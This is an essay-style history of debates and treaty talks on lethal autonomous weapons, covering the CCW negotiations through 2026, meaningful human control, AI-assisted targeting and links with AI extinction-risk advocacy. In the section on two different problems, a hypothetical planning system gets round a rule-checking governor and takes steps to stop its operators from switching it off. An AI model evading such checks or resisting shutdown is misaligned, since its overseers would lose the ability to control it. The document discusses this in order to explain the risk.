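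Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that in November 2013 the members agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May on what they called lethal autonomous weapons systems. This first mandate allowed them only to talk, so a state that opposed any new treaty could accept it and give up almost nothing. The consensus is therefore not evidence that 117 governments were worried about killer robots, let alone that they favoured a ban.

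Alston later wrote that the United Nations' new attention to the subject owed much to Sharkey's "pioneering work". An adviser at the French defence ministry similarly credited Sharkey with helping to put the ethics of robotic weapons on the French and European defence agenda. This is relevant because a French diplomat chaired the expert meeting. But both statements come from the University of Sheffield's collection, and neither describes how any government decided to support the mandate. The Campaign had also been lobbying all year, Heyns had reported, and drones were constantly in the news. The evidence does not show how much each of these mattered.

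### Arkin and Sharkey before the diplomats

The experts met for four days, from 13 to 16 May 2014. Arkin and Sharkey debated whether autonomous weapons could technically comply with the laws of war, and Asaro argued that humans should always control the decision to kill. These invitations are the most direct evidence in this history that the academic debate had influence, because they put people who had been arguing in journals in front of the governments that would have to decide. The organisers invited Arkin as well as the critics, evidently because they thought diplomats needed to hear his position.

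According to his account for ICRAC, Sharkey asked the delegates to think about human control instead of autonomy. This was shrewd, because a decade of argument had produced no agreed meaning of "autonomous", and diplomats could discuss what a person must do without first agreeing on how clever the machine was. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain were among the countries that stressed "meaningful human control" over attacks, though that phrase did not come from Sharkey's speech, since Article 36 had been promoting it since 2013. The United States preferred "appropriate" human involvement, much as it had in Directive 3000.09.

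Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan, none of them a leading developer of military robots, called for a ban. No country argued vigorously for the weapons, but Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of their advantages. On the last morning, 24 countries discussed the next step, and none objected to continuing. The Campaign wanted a more formal process, with weeks of talks instead of days. The members would decide on that in November, again by consensus.

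## What have governments done with these arguments since 2014?

In November 2014 the members of the CCW agreed to continue discussing autonomous weapons, and they were still discussing them twelve years later. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that experts met informally again in 2015 and 2016. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the members then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them. The table shows how the experts' instructions changed.

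| Year of decision | What the members asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss questions about the technology |
| 2021 | "Elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | Formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and report in 2028 |

The wording for 2021 and 2023 comes from the members' decisions, which United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025) reproduce. An "instrument" can be a binding treaty or a non-binding document, and much of the disagreement has been about which it should be.

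### From blame to control

Diplomats' working phrase became "meaningful human control", but they still discussed the responsibility gap. In March 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that some states wanted new rules to close "accountability gaps" in the law, as ThePrint reported.

Matthias's premise that people deserve blame only for what they control connects the two phrases. Campaigners want states to guarantee control so that somebody can be blamed. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the Campaign now calls itself, told the experts in March that meaningful responsibility was possible only with meaningful human control.

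A requirement for human control was easier to negotiate because a state can impose it before anyone dies, by limiting where a weapon goes, how long it runs and what it may attack. People who agreed with Sharkey about civilians, with Asaro about human judgment or with Sparrow about responsibility could all support it.

The phrase leaves open how much control is enough. Suppose one officer approves 80 targets in an hour, spending 45 seconds on each. Another studies a weapon's test results, then sends it to destroy tanks in empty desert for two hours without approving individual targets. Only the first officer is in the loop, but the second probably has a better idea of what will happen.

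In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact definition of meaningful human control. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and her own moral responsibility for its effects. If there is such a person, there is no responsibility gap. But a treaty would still have to specify how well she must understand the weapon, which is hard to do for a system that learned to recognise its targets from examples.

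The experts did not keep the word "meaningful" in their text. By 2025 their draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", closer to the American preference for "appropriate". Delegations spent part of a week that September debating what this meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later they had settled on "control and human judgment". UNODA's page for that session lists a side event about the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

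Hours before the group adopted its final report, Turkey's delegate said that his country read these words as setting no legal standard beyond existing law and not requiring constant direct human control of a weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. States that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could both accept the wording, partly because it committed them to little.

### Declaring somebody responsible

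In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles. One was that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principle applies to the weapon's whole life cycle, so it could cover designers and buyers as well as officers.

Sparrow agreed that nobody could hold the machine responsible, but he asked whether it would be fair to blame any of the people. The principle does not answer this question, because it assigns responsibility to humans without showing that any of them had enough control to deserve blame. Sparrow had already rejected a similar solution as unjust to the commanding officer. The principle still has some value, because a government that accepts it cannot easily excuse an unlawful attack by saying that the computer chose the target.

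A later draft came closer to an answer. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which the group was using in December 2025, repeated that accountability cannot pass to machines, and listed measures that states should take to keep control. Among them were:

- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate the weapon's effects
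- a bar on weapons significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

The valley drone that killed nine surrendering soldiers would probably have failed at least two of the draft's conditions, because it revised what it treated as an attack and it hunted people. A colonel who used only weapons that met the conditions would have a much better idea of what she was sending out, so it would be fairer to blame her for the results. The conditions would avoid Sparrow's problem by keeping armies from using the weapons that cause it, but they don't refute his argument, and the draft said only that states "should" take these measures.

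Several such conditions were dropped in the final week. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan's (2026) dispatch on the same report for China's Xinhua news agency, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, adds that the two countries removed requirements for the weapons to work predictably and reliably and for users to consider ethics. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

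The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result" at a meeting the following week, which is recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The American delegate praised the agreement on human judgment and said that other topics had needed more time. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. France said that limits on a weapon's ability to change its mission parameters were among the elements still missing.

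The report kept its provisions on responsibility but lost some of the conditions that would make it fair to hold an officer responsible. How much this matters depends on what existing law already requires. In an August working paper, ICRC (2026) had argued that the draft's requirements for predictability and reliability put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. If so, removing them did not make unpredictable weapons lawful, but it made the law easier to dispute. In den Bosch also said the report still required that people can understand a weapon's likely effects.

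### The conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had meanwhile grown. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2023. A second, resolution 79/62, led to consultations in New York in 2025, and the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* contains a briefing for them on the experts' work. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for another resolution in an Assembly committee on 29 October 2026. These resolutions are not binding, and voting for one does not commit a country to joining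 a treaty.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador suggested finishing in 2028 instead. By midweek, the campaigners' count of states supporting a treaty had reached 98 (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

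Supporters of negotiations argued that the technology was advancing too quickly to delay and that more discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Austria had said in September that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. South Africa also wanted negotiations, but warned against moving them outside the CCW because the major military powers might not take part.

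Russia held that existing law fully covers these weapons and that each state should decide how to keep humans in control. It saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and thought the weapons had big advantages from the standpoint of humanitarian law. This last view is close to Arkin's hypothesis, but Arkin wanted armies to wait until somebody had shown it to be true. The United States also considered existing law sufficient, and India worried about stigmatising a new technology.

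Any one of the 128 members could block a decision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

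*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from the standpoint of Lex International, an advocacy group. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

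The members accepted this on Saturday 21 November, with 2028 as the new end date. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty had given way because they feared leaving with nothing. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The Swiss government, whose ambassador had presided, welcomed "a significant step forward" in a statement quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

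In 2021, the members had already asked the experts to "elaborate" something by consensus. The experts must now produce an instrument, not just measures or elements of one. The members have not decided whether it will be binding, and Russia or the United States can still veto a binding version in 2028.

### The school in Minab

While diplomats argued about fully autonomous weapons, the United States was using AI to help people choose targets. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the American military used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to identify almost 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. The software company Palantir supplied the Maven targeting system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time.

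One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, from November 2026, describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. Palantir disputes the claim about AI and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the role of AI remains unproven.

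If Amodei is right about the final decision, no machine chose to attack the school, so this was not the kind of case Sparrow had in mind. People approved the target, maintained the intelligence files and decided how fast to strike. The main problem so far is that no one has been held to account. Almost nine months after the war began, the public did not know who had done what.

The case could still contain a smaller responsibility gap. One team checking 1,000 targets in turn over 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams would have almost half an hour. Officers may also have prepared many of the targets before the war. If the person who approved the strike saw an old record and had no time to question it, she is in much the same position as Sparrow's fighter pilot, and blaming her might be unfair. But somebody decided to work at that speed with those records, and on Himmelreich's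 view that person is responsible for the risk. Only an investigation could establish which of these things happened.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic asked the government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, from November 2026. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court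 to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Sparrow argued that designers could pass on responsibility with a warning, but Anthropic also wanted a promise about how its model would be used. If a government refuses such a promise and then puts the model in a weapon that kills the wrong people, it can hardly blame the supplier. The security argument also has some force, since an army that depends on a model has reason to fear a supplier who could change the model's behaviour during a war.

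The dispute was about future uses, so there was no attack for anyone to answer for. The officials who would be responsible for deciding to put Claude in a weapon are easy to identify, but the company could not hold them to a limit in advance. That leaves any limit to the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but the new version had not appeared by late September.

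## How did the debate join up with worries about AI and human extinction?

Before 2015, the people arguing about killer robots had little contact with the people who feared that AI might wipe out humanity. In March 2008, though, Arkin published part of the mathematics behind his governor at a Memphis conference, the first on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what a human mind can do. On LessWrong, an online forum where many readers took the risk of extinction seriously, a commenter skimming the Navy's report on robot ethics noticed a passing reference to "friendliness theory", an early name for research on making a powerful AI want what is good for people. The commenter thought the report had glossed over the difficult part, how to give a machine a correct morality. In another LessWrong thread, *Near-Term Risk*, somebody asked why killer robots were worth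 discussing there, but was happy to talk about them for the same reason as time travel in Harry Potter fan fiction.

### Two different problems

Arkin saw the main danger as a robot breaking a known rule or misjudging what was in front of it. People who worried about extinction were thinking of systems more capable than their makers. Nobody had a list of rules that would be safe to give such a system, or a way to make sure it followed them.

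Suppose an army tells a very capable planning system to end a siege with as few losses as possible. A governor like Arkin's would block a missile aimed at a hospital. The system might instead cut off the city's electricity, which would kill the patients without firing a weapon that the governor could check. It might also work out that its operators could switch it off before it finished, and take steps to prevent that. The army could add a rule about power stations, but a system that plans better than the people who write its rules would probably find another method they had not thought of.

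In July 2009 the New York Times reported on a closed meeting of leading AI researchers and presented the worry as machines that might "outsmart" people. The Mind Hacks blog post *A war of algorithms* (2009) replied that the real issue was whether machines would "outdumb" us, because people were giving them responsibilities beyond their limited abilities. Sharkey's objections were mostly about machines that were too stupid for their job, while those worried about extinction feared machines that were too clever, which helps explain why neither side found the other's work very useful.

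### Russell changes the argument

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, did the most to connect the two groups. Russell (2022) recalls that Human Rights Watch emailed him in February 2013 to ask for his support, using its example of the children with toy guns. After some confusion, he suggested starting with a code of conduct that would forbid computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill humans.

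In 2015 he told the diplomats in Geneva that a weapon's autonomy was no more mysterious than that of a chess program, whose programmers press "start" and do not choose its moves. He also expected the weapons much sooner than campaigners did. A group of Nobel Peace Prize winners had said 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". A self-driving car can't be allowed to make mistakes, but an army might be content with a weapon that works 80% of the time, and could send three instead of one. If their failures were independent, at least one of the three would succeed 99% of the time.

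Russell's main argument was about scale. An army that wants to attack with a million remotely controlled drones needs an enormous number of pilots. If the drones choose their own targets, a handful of people could launch all of them at once. Russell expected such drones to become very small and cheap, and thought a shipping container might hold a million. He concluded that autonomous weapons would become cheap, selective weapons of mass destruction.

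Sharkey had objected that robots could not tell one kind of person from another. Russell feared that owners of robots with this ability might order them to kill every man of fighting age in a city, or everyone in an ethnic group. Better recognition would therefore reduce Sharkey's worry but make the killings Russell feared easier to carry out. Arkin's governor would not help, since anyone planning a massacre would leave it out. The responsibility gap also matters less here, because whoever launched the swarm would plainly be guilty of murder, though identifying that person would be difficult.

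Russell came to think that campaigners had made "a strategic mistake" by concentrating on accidental attacks on civilians. He mentions the "accountability gap" only briefly, along with the reply that existing law on criminal intent and negligence already covers it. He doubted that moral arguments would move governments that distrusted each other's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest. As a precedent he cited biological weapons, which American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 could become cheap and widespread. President Nixon, persuaded that they would make the United States less safe, renounced them in 1969. Russell's talk in Geneva left the American and British delegations unconvinced, but the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked it much more.

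### The open letter of July 2015

Russell then had the idea for an open letter, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and other technologies, published it. Russell and Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, announced it at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July. In *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped organise the letter, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the first signers. Russell later put the number of researchers at 4,667, and the institute's website now shows 34,378 signatures in all.

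The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) said that the weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". It predicted that an arms race would turn them into "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every major army to mass-produce and for terrorists and dictators to buy on the black market. It called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It also warned, as Lin and colleagues had in the Navy's report, that military uses could cause a public backlash against the whole field.

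The letter was linked to worries about extinction by the people who organised and signed it, though it contains nothing about extinction or machines cleverer than people. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists two co-founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge among the signers, along with its advisers Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter also contains no argument that robots would break the laws of war or that nobody would be responsible for them. In some ways this returned the debate to arms control, where ICRAC had started in 2009, though ICRAC's founders had worried more about accidental wars between states than about terrorists. One of those founders, Asaro, took up the new argument a week later in Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

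### Could anyone stop the weapons?

Objections appeared within days. In *We should not ban 'Killer Robots,' and here's why*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Ackerman (2015) argued that nobody could prevent such robots from existing, so engineers should work on making them ethical. In August, Arkin made his usual case against an outright ban in the same magazine (Georgia Tech, 2015).

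Ackerman was probably right that a determined engineer could always build an armed robot. But the letter was about mass production, and a treaty is more likely to stop factories from making a million drones than to stop one person from making one. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh, who replied to Ackerman in the magazine, could also accept Arkin's point that a careful army's robots might behave better than its soldiers, because their case depended on what other buyers would do with the same technology. Arkin could answer that a ban might restrain the careful army but not the other buyers.

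Jai Galliott, a researcher on military robots, had once supported ICRAC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. But Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". Walsh, in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, lists among Galliott's arguments the claim that no robot can really kill without human intervention. This resembles Robillard's claim that the machine decides nothing. Galliott's argument may be a good reply to Sparrow, but it does little to answer Russell, whose attacker intervenes once and kills a great many people.

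Limiting the ban to "offensive" weapons created another difficulty. The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* points out that the signers, unlike the Campaign, apparently accepted defensive autonomous weapons. This exempts guns like the Phalanx, but a drone built to guard a border can usually be used to attack across it.

### Grants, a principle and a second letter

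The Future of Life Institute also funded research through its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, with money from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Most of the projects concerned AI in general, including some on systems more intelligent than people. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Heather Roff received a grant to study how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control".

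Future of Life Institute's *Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents* describes Asaro's $116,974 grant to study who should be liable when an AI system causes harm that its makers could not predict. The study applied the question Matthias and Sparrow had asked to self-driving cars and shopping assistants. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI* quotes Asaro as expecting AI systems to be "largely indifferent to us" but still able to do great harm if people designed them badly, a view that many people who feared extinction would have shared.

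The phrase "meaningful human control" also appeared in a project unrelated to weapons. In the project's summary, the researcher argued that asking a person to make every decision becomes too limiting and expensive as AI grows more capable, and proposed to study systems that make the decisions a human operator would have made if asked. Military planners had made a similar complaint about keeping a human in the loop. But the proposed solution would worry Asaro, because it replaces a person's judgment with a prediction of it.

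In January 2017 the institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where participants endorsed a set of principles for AI. The eighteenth reads "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the institute, reports that it received more support than any other principle when the institute polled AI researchers. But the principle is weaker than the 2015 letter. Arkin could have accepted it, since a person can oppose an arms race without opposing the weapons themselves.

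That August, more than 100 people, many of them founders of AI and robotics companies, wrote to the United Nations. Engadget reports that they asked the UN to protect civilians from misuse of such weapons, which they feared would appeal to despots. Musk signed this letter too. The companies' involvement made it harder to dismiss the subject as academic, although few of them made weapons, so most had little to lose.

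### "Slaughterbots"

Journalists kept illustrating the subject with pictures from the Terminator films, which suggested that the danger was a conscious machine that hated people. Russell wanted to show a more realistic danger, so in 2017 he and the institute made a short film, "Slaughterbots". In one storyline, an arms company's chief executive demonstrates a tiny drone that recognises a person's face and kills them. In the other, unknown attackers use the drones to murder members of the US Congress and university students.

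The film premiered at the Geneva talks in November 2017. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Some of Russell's AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. According to *Drone Swarms*, the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

Its best-known critic was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive. In an IEEE Spectrum article that CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) introduces, he judged that the film worked well as propaganda and failed as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed. He disputed four other assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes:

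- governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction
- there is no effective defence against them
- governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists
- terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and their colleague Ariel Conn wrote a point-by-point reply. Russell's argument about scale answers the first assumption fairly well, because governments would not need to intend mass destruction. An army that bought 100,000 small drones to fight enemy infantry would also have the means to massacre a city. The other three assumptions matter mainly for the film's story about terrorists. A government that wanted to kill part of its own population would already have the drones, and its victims would have no army to defend them.

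Scharre concluded in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that people who agree about a technology can still disagree about how institutions will react to it. He mentioned a then-recent attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones. He expected more such attacks, with more drones and greater autonomy, but did not think non-state groups would cause mass destruction.

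Events since then have given each side some support. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, attributes 80% of casualties in the war in Ukraine to drones, some of which cost about $500. Cheap drones have become a major weapon, as Russell predicted. But defences stop 75% of some types, and people still pilot most drones, so an attack needs many operators. Choussat expects both limits to weaken and argues that states should prepare now for autonomous drones as weapons of mass destruction.

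### Practice or distraction?

People who worried about extinction disagreed about whether they should care about autonomous weapons. Aguirre (2020) made the fullest case that they should, in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He thought that governing powerful AI would require rival states to cooperate, and that autonomous weapons were a good place to practise because they were unpopular and few companies yet profited from them. Autonomous weapons also pose a technical problem similar to that of powerful AI. An army wants to predict what its weapons will do, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon, so armies will be tempted to build machines that even they cannot predict.

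Aguirre also thought the weapons could lead to nuclear war. Suppose robots replace soldiers in a war and save *N* lives, but raise the probability of a nuclear war that would kill *M* people by an amount *d*. On average, the robots cost more lives than they save if

*d* × *M* > *N*

If *N* is 20,000 and *M* is 2 billion, an increase of one in 100,000 in the chance of nuclear war is enough to cancel the benefit. This shows how much more escalation matters than soldiers' lives, but it also means the result depends on a change too small for anyone to measure. If robots made nuclear war less likely by the same amount, perhaps because leaders felt less pressure to avenge lost machines, the number of lives saved would double. The argument therefore depends on reasons for thinking that robots make escalation more likely, such as the speed at which they would react to each other.

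Commenters on LessWrong were sceptical. One worried that a weapons treaty would do little about military AI and "spend all the goodwill" that countries and companies had for regulating AI. This commenter saw at least a 30% chance that the first very powerful AI would come from science or business, where a treaty about warfare might be the wrong model. Aguirre saw no reason to think the supply of goodwill was fixed, and expected one agreement to make the next easier. He conceded that the work would matter less if armies played little part in developing AGI.

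A second commenter, whom Aguirre calls Oliver, thought most regulation did harm and that the institute had not shown its proposals would work. He disliked its viral videos and strong rhetoric. He argued that if campaigners exaggerated about weapons, governments would have less reason to trust them later about the larger danger. Aguirre replied that the right comparison was with arms treaties such as the ban on biological weapons, which he considered almost entirely beneficial.

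Aguirre had also heard privately that the campaign might antagonise the US military and that its supporters might lose influence on other matters. He answered that limits on these weapons would serve American security, and that the government and the armed forces contain many people with different interests. Neither side had much evidence about goodwill. Oliver's point about trust seems stronger, because it applies even if goodwill is not limited, but it is more an argument against exaggeration than against a treaty.

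Others called the film a distraction from the risk of AI that improves itself without limit. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They could become even a global catastrophic risk only if AGI arrived late, drones cost less than a dollar each, defences lagged behind, and armies adopted swarms as strategic weapons for killing civilians. On this analysis, the weapons mainly contribute to other dangers, which is close to Aguirre's argument about nuclear war.

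### What each side gained

The campaigners against lethal robots gained the support of thousands of people who built AI. One was Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom Stop Killer Robots named when it welcomed the 2015 letter. These signers could tell diplomats with some authority that the weapons were close. The campaigners also gained an argument that did not depend on the laws of war or any theory of blame. The press gradually replaced pictures of the Terminator with pictures from "Slaughterbots".

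The people worried about extinction gained practice in organising researchers and talking to governments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, this time calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and collected 31,810 signatures. They did not gain the precedent Aguirre hoped for. Russell wrote in 2022 that advocacy, publicity and small expert meetings had "all yielded little progress so far". Researchers working on how to control advanced AI also paid little attention to autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapons*, the AI Alignment Forum page started by plex (2021), listed only two posts in early 2026.

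The alliance also exposed a disagreement about what to ban. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they discussed banning only weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload, on the model of an 1868 declaration against exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Such a ban would rule out swarms of tiny drones but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Russell thought the compromise would be better than nothing, but he also saw that it would mean accepting in practice that machines may decide whom to kill, which Asaro and Sparrow had set out to prevent.

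## Why did this part of machine ethics influence policy most?

Lethal robots were the only topic in the machine ethics of the 2000s to become the subject of regular treaty talks. Researchers also argued about robots that look after children and old people, and about how a machine could reason about right and wrong in general.

### Did it really have the most influence?

Research can influence policy when officials cite it, or when governments keep discussing its subject or change their rules. The table compares the three subjects.

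| Measure | Lethal robots | Care robots | General moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report by a UN human rights expert | 2010 and 2013 | 2017 | None known |
| Regular treaty talks | Since 2014 | None | None |
| Early government action | Pentagon directive, 2012 | European Parliament resolution, 2017 | German law on driverless cars, 2021 |
| Treaty | None | None | None |

Lethal robots received more international attention than other topics in machine ethics, and received it earlier. The University of Sheffield reports that a 2013 policy document for the European Parliament cited Sharkey extensively, and that four countries used his findings in training officers. The Pentagon's directive is weaker evidence of academic influence, because nothing shows that the academics caused it.

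Binding law has gone further on driverless cars than on lethal robots. Since 2021, German law has required that a driverless car facing an unavoidable accident give human life the highest priority and not choose between people by their personal characteristics. That is much closer to a moral rule for a machine than anything states have agreed about weapons. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes. The European Parliament's resolution, which warned that replacing people with robots could dehumanise care, had no legal force.

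Care robots are an especially useful comparison because some of the same people wrote about them and about lethal robots. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 against handing the care of old people to robots, and Noel and Amanda Sharkey warned about robot nannies in 2010. Robert Sparrow argued just as well about care robots, and Noel Sharkey was just as good at getting publicity. Most of the difference in policy influence must therefore come from something about weapons or about the people who took up the issue.

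### A body of law and a place to discuss it

The laws of war let critics turn philosophical doubts into legal claims. A diplomat who had never read Sharkey could understand that a robot unable to tell civilians from fighters would break the rule of distinction. States that joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of new weapons under its Article 36. By contrast, the laws governing care homes are mostly national and deal more with safety and neglect than with how much human company an old person should have.

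The same body of law also helped opponents of a treaty. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that if campaigners object that the weapons cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, the weapons become acceptable once people think they can. Governments that opposed a treaty also argued that existing law was enough.

The CCW gave governments somewhere to discuss the subject without setting up a new body. But neither the law nor the forum explains the timing, since both existed long before the debate began. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2011) compared two weapons that campaigners had taken up, landmines and blinding lasers, with two that they had neglected, autonomous weapons and depleted uranium ammunition, which critics blame for illness in war zones. Two years before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, killer robots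 were therefore an example of an issue that had failed to catch on.

The CCW later became an obstacle. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt, while the robot campaigners stayed for ten years. Human Rights Watch (2022) called for separate negotiations where a majority could decide.

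### Campaigners who had done it before

The earlier bans showed how a weapon could be banned. In the case of blinding lasers, the Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 and gradually persuaded governments that deliberately blinding soldiers was inhumane. States banned the weapons in 1995, before they were in widespread use.

The landmine campaign, which six organisations founded in 1992, was much more public. Campaigners collected casualty figures, showed photographs of people who had lost limbs, and demanded a total ban. When states in the CCW agreed only to restrictions, Canada led separate talks that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and states signed a treaty in 1997. Campaigners then used much the same approach against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and won a treaty in 2008.

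Many of these people went on to work on robots. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’*, traced careers, interviewed campaigners and mapped the links between organisations' websites. They found that seven of the eight groups on the robot campaign's first steering committee had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who had been. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the robot campaign for Human Rights Watch, had helped Jody Williams run the landmine campaign. Richard Moyes, a founder of Article 36, had worked on landmines and cluster munitions.

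Scholars disagree about how these campaigners came to choose robots. Carpenter argues that a few well-connected organisations decide which causes get attention. Early in *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she recalls asking disarmament groups about autonomous weapons in 2009. One person replied, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." She thinks attitudes began to change in September 2011, when Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the Red Cross, discussed the weapons in a speech. They changed much faster after Human Rights Watch published "Losing Humanity" in November 2012. Within a month, nine organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign.

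Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen give more weight to individual professionals, who look for a new issue that suits their skills and contacts when an old campaign winds down. They note that Kellenberger talked about cyberwarfare and drones first, and asked his audience to consider whether robots might kill fewer civilians, which was far from calling for a ban. Moyes had been interested in banning the weapons since March 2008, but found little support at the organisation where he worked. After the cluster munitions treaty took effect in 2010, he and a colleague set up Article 36, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons in March 2012. On this account, Human Rights Watch then moved quickly so that others would not define the issue first.

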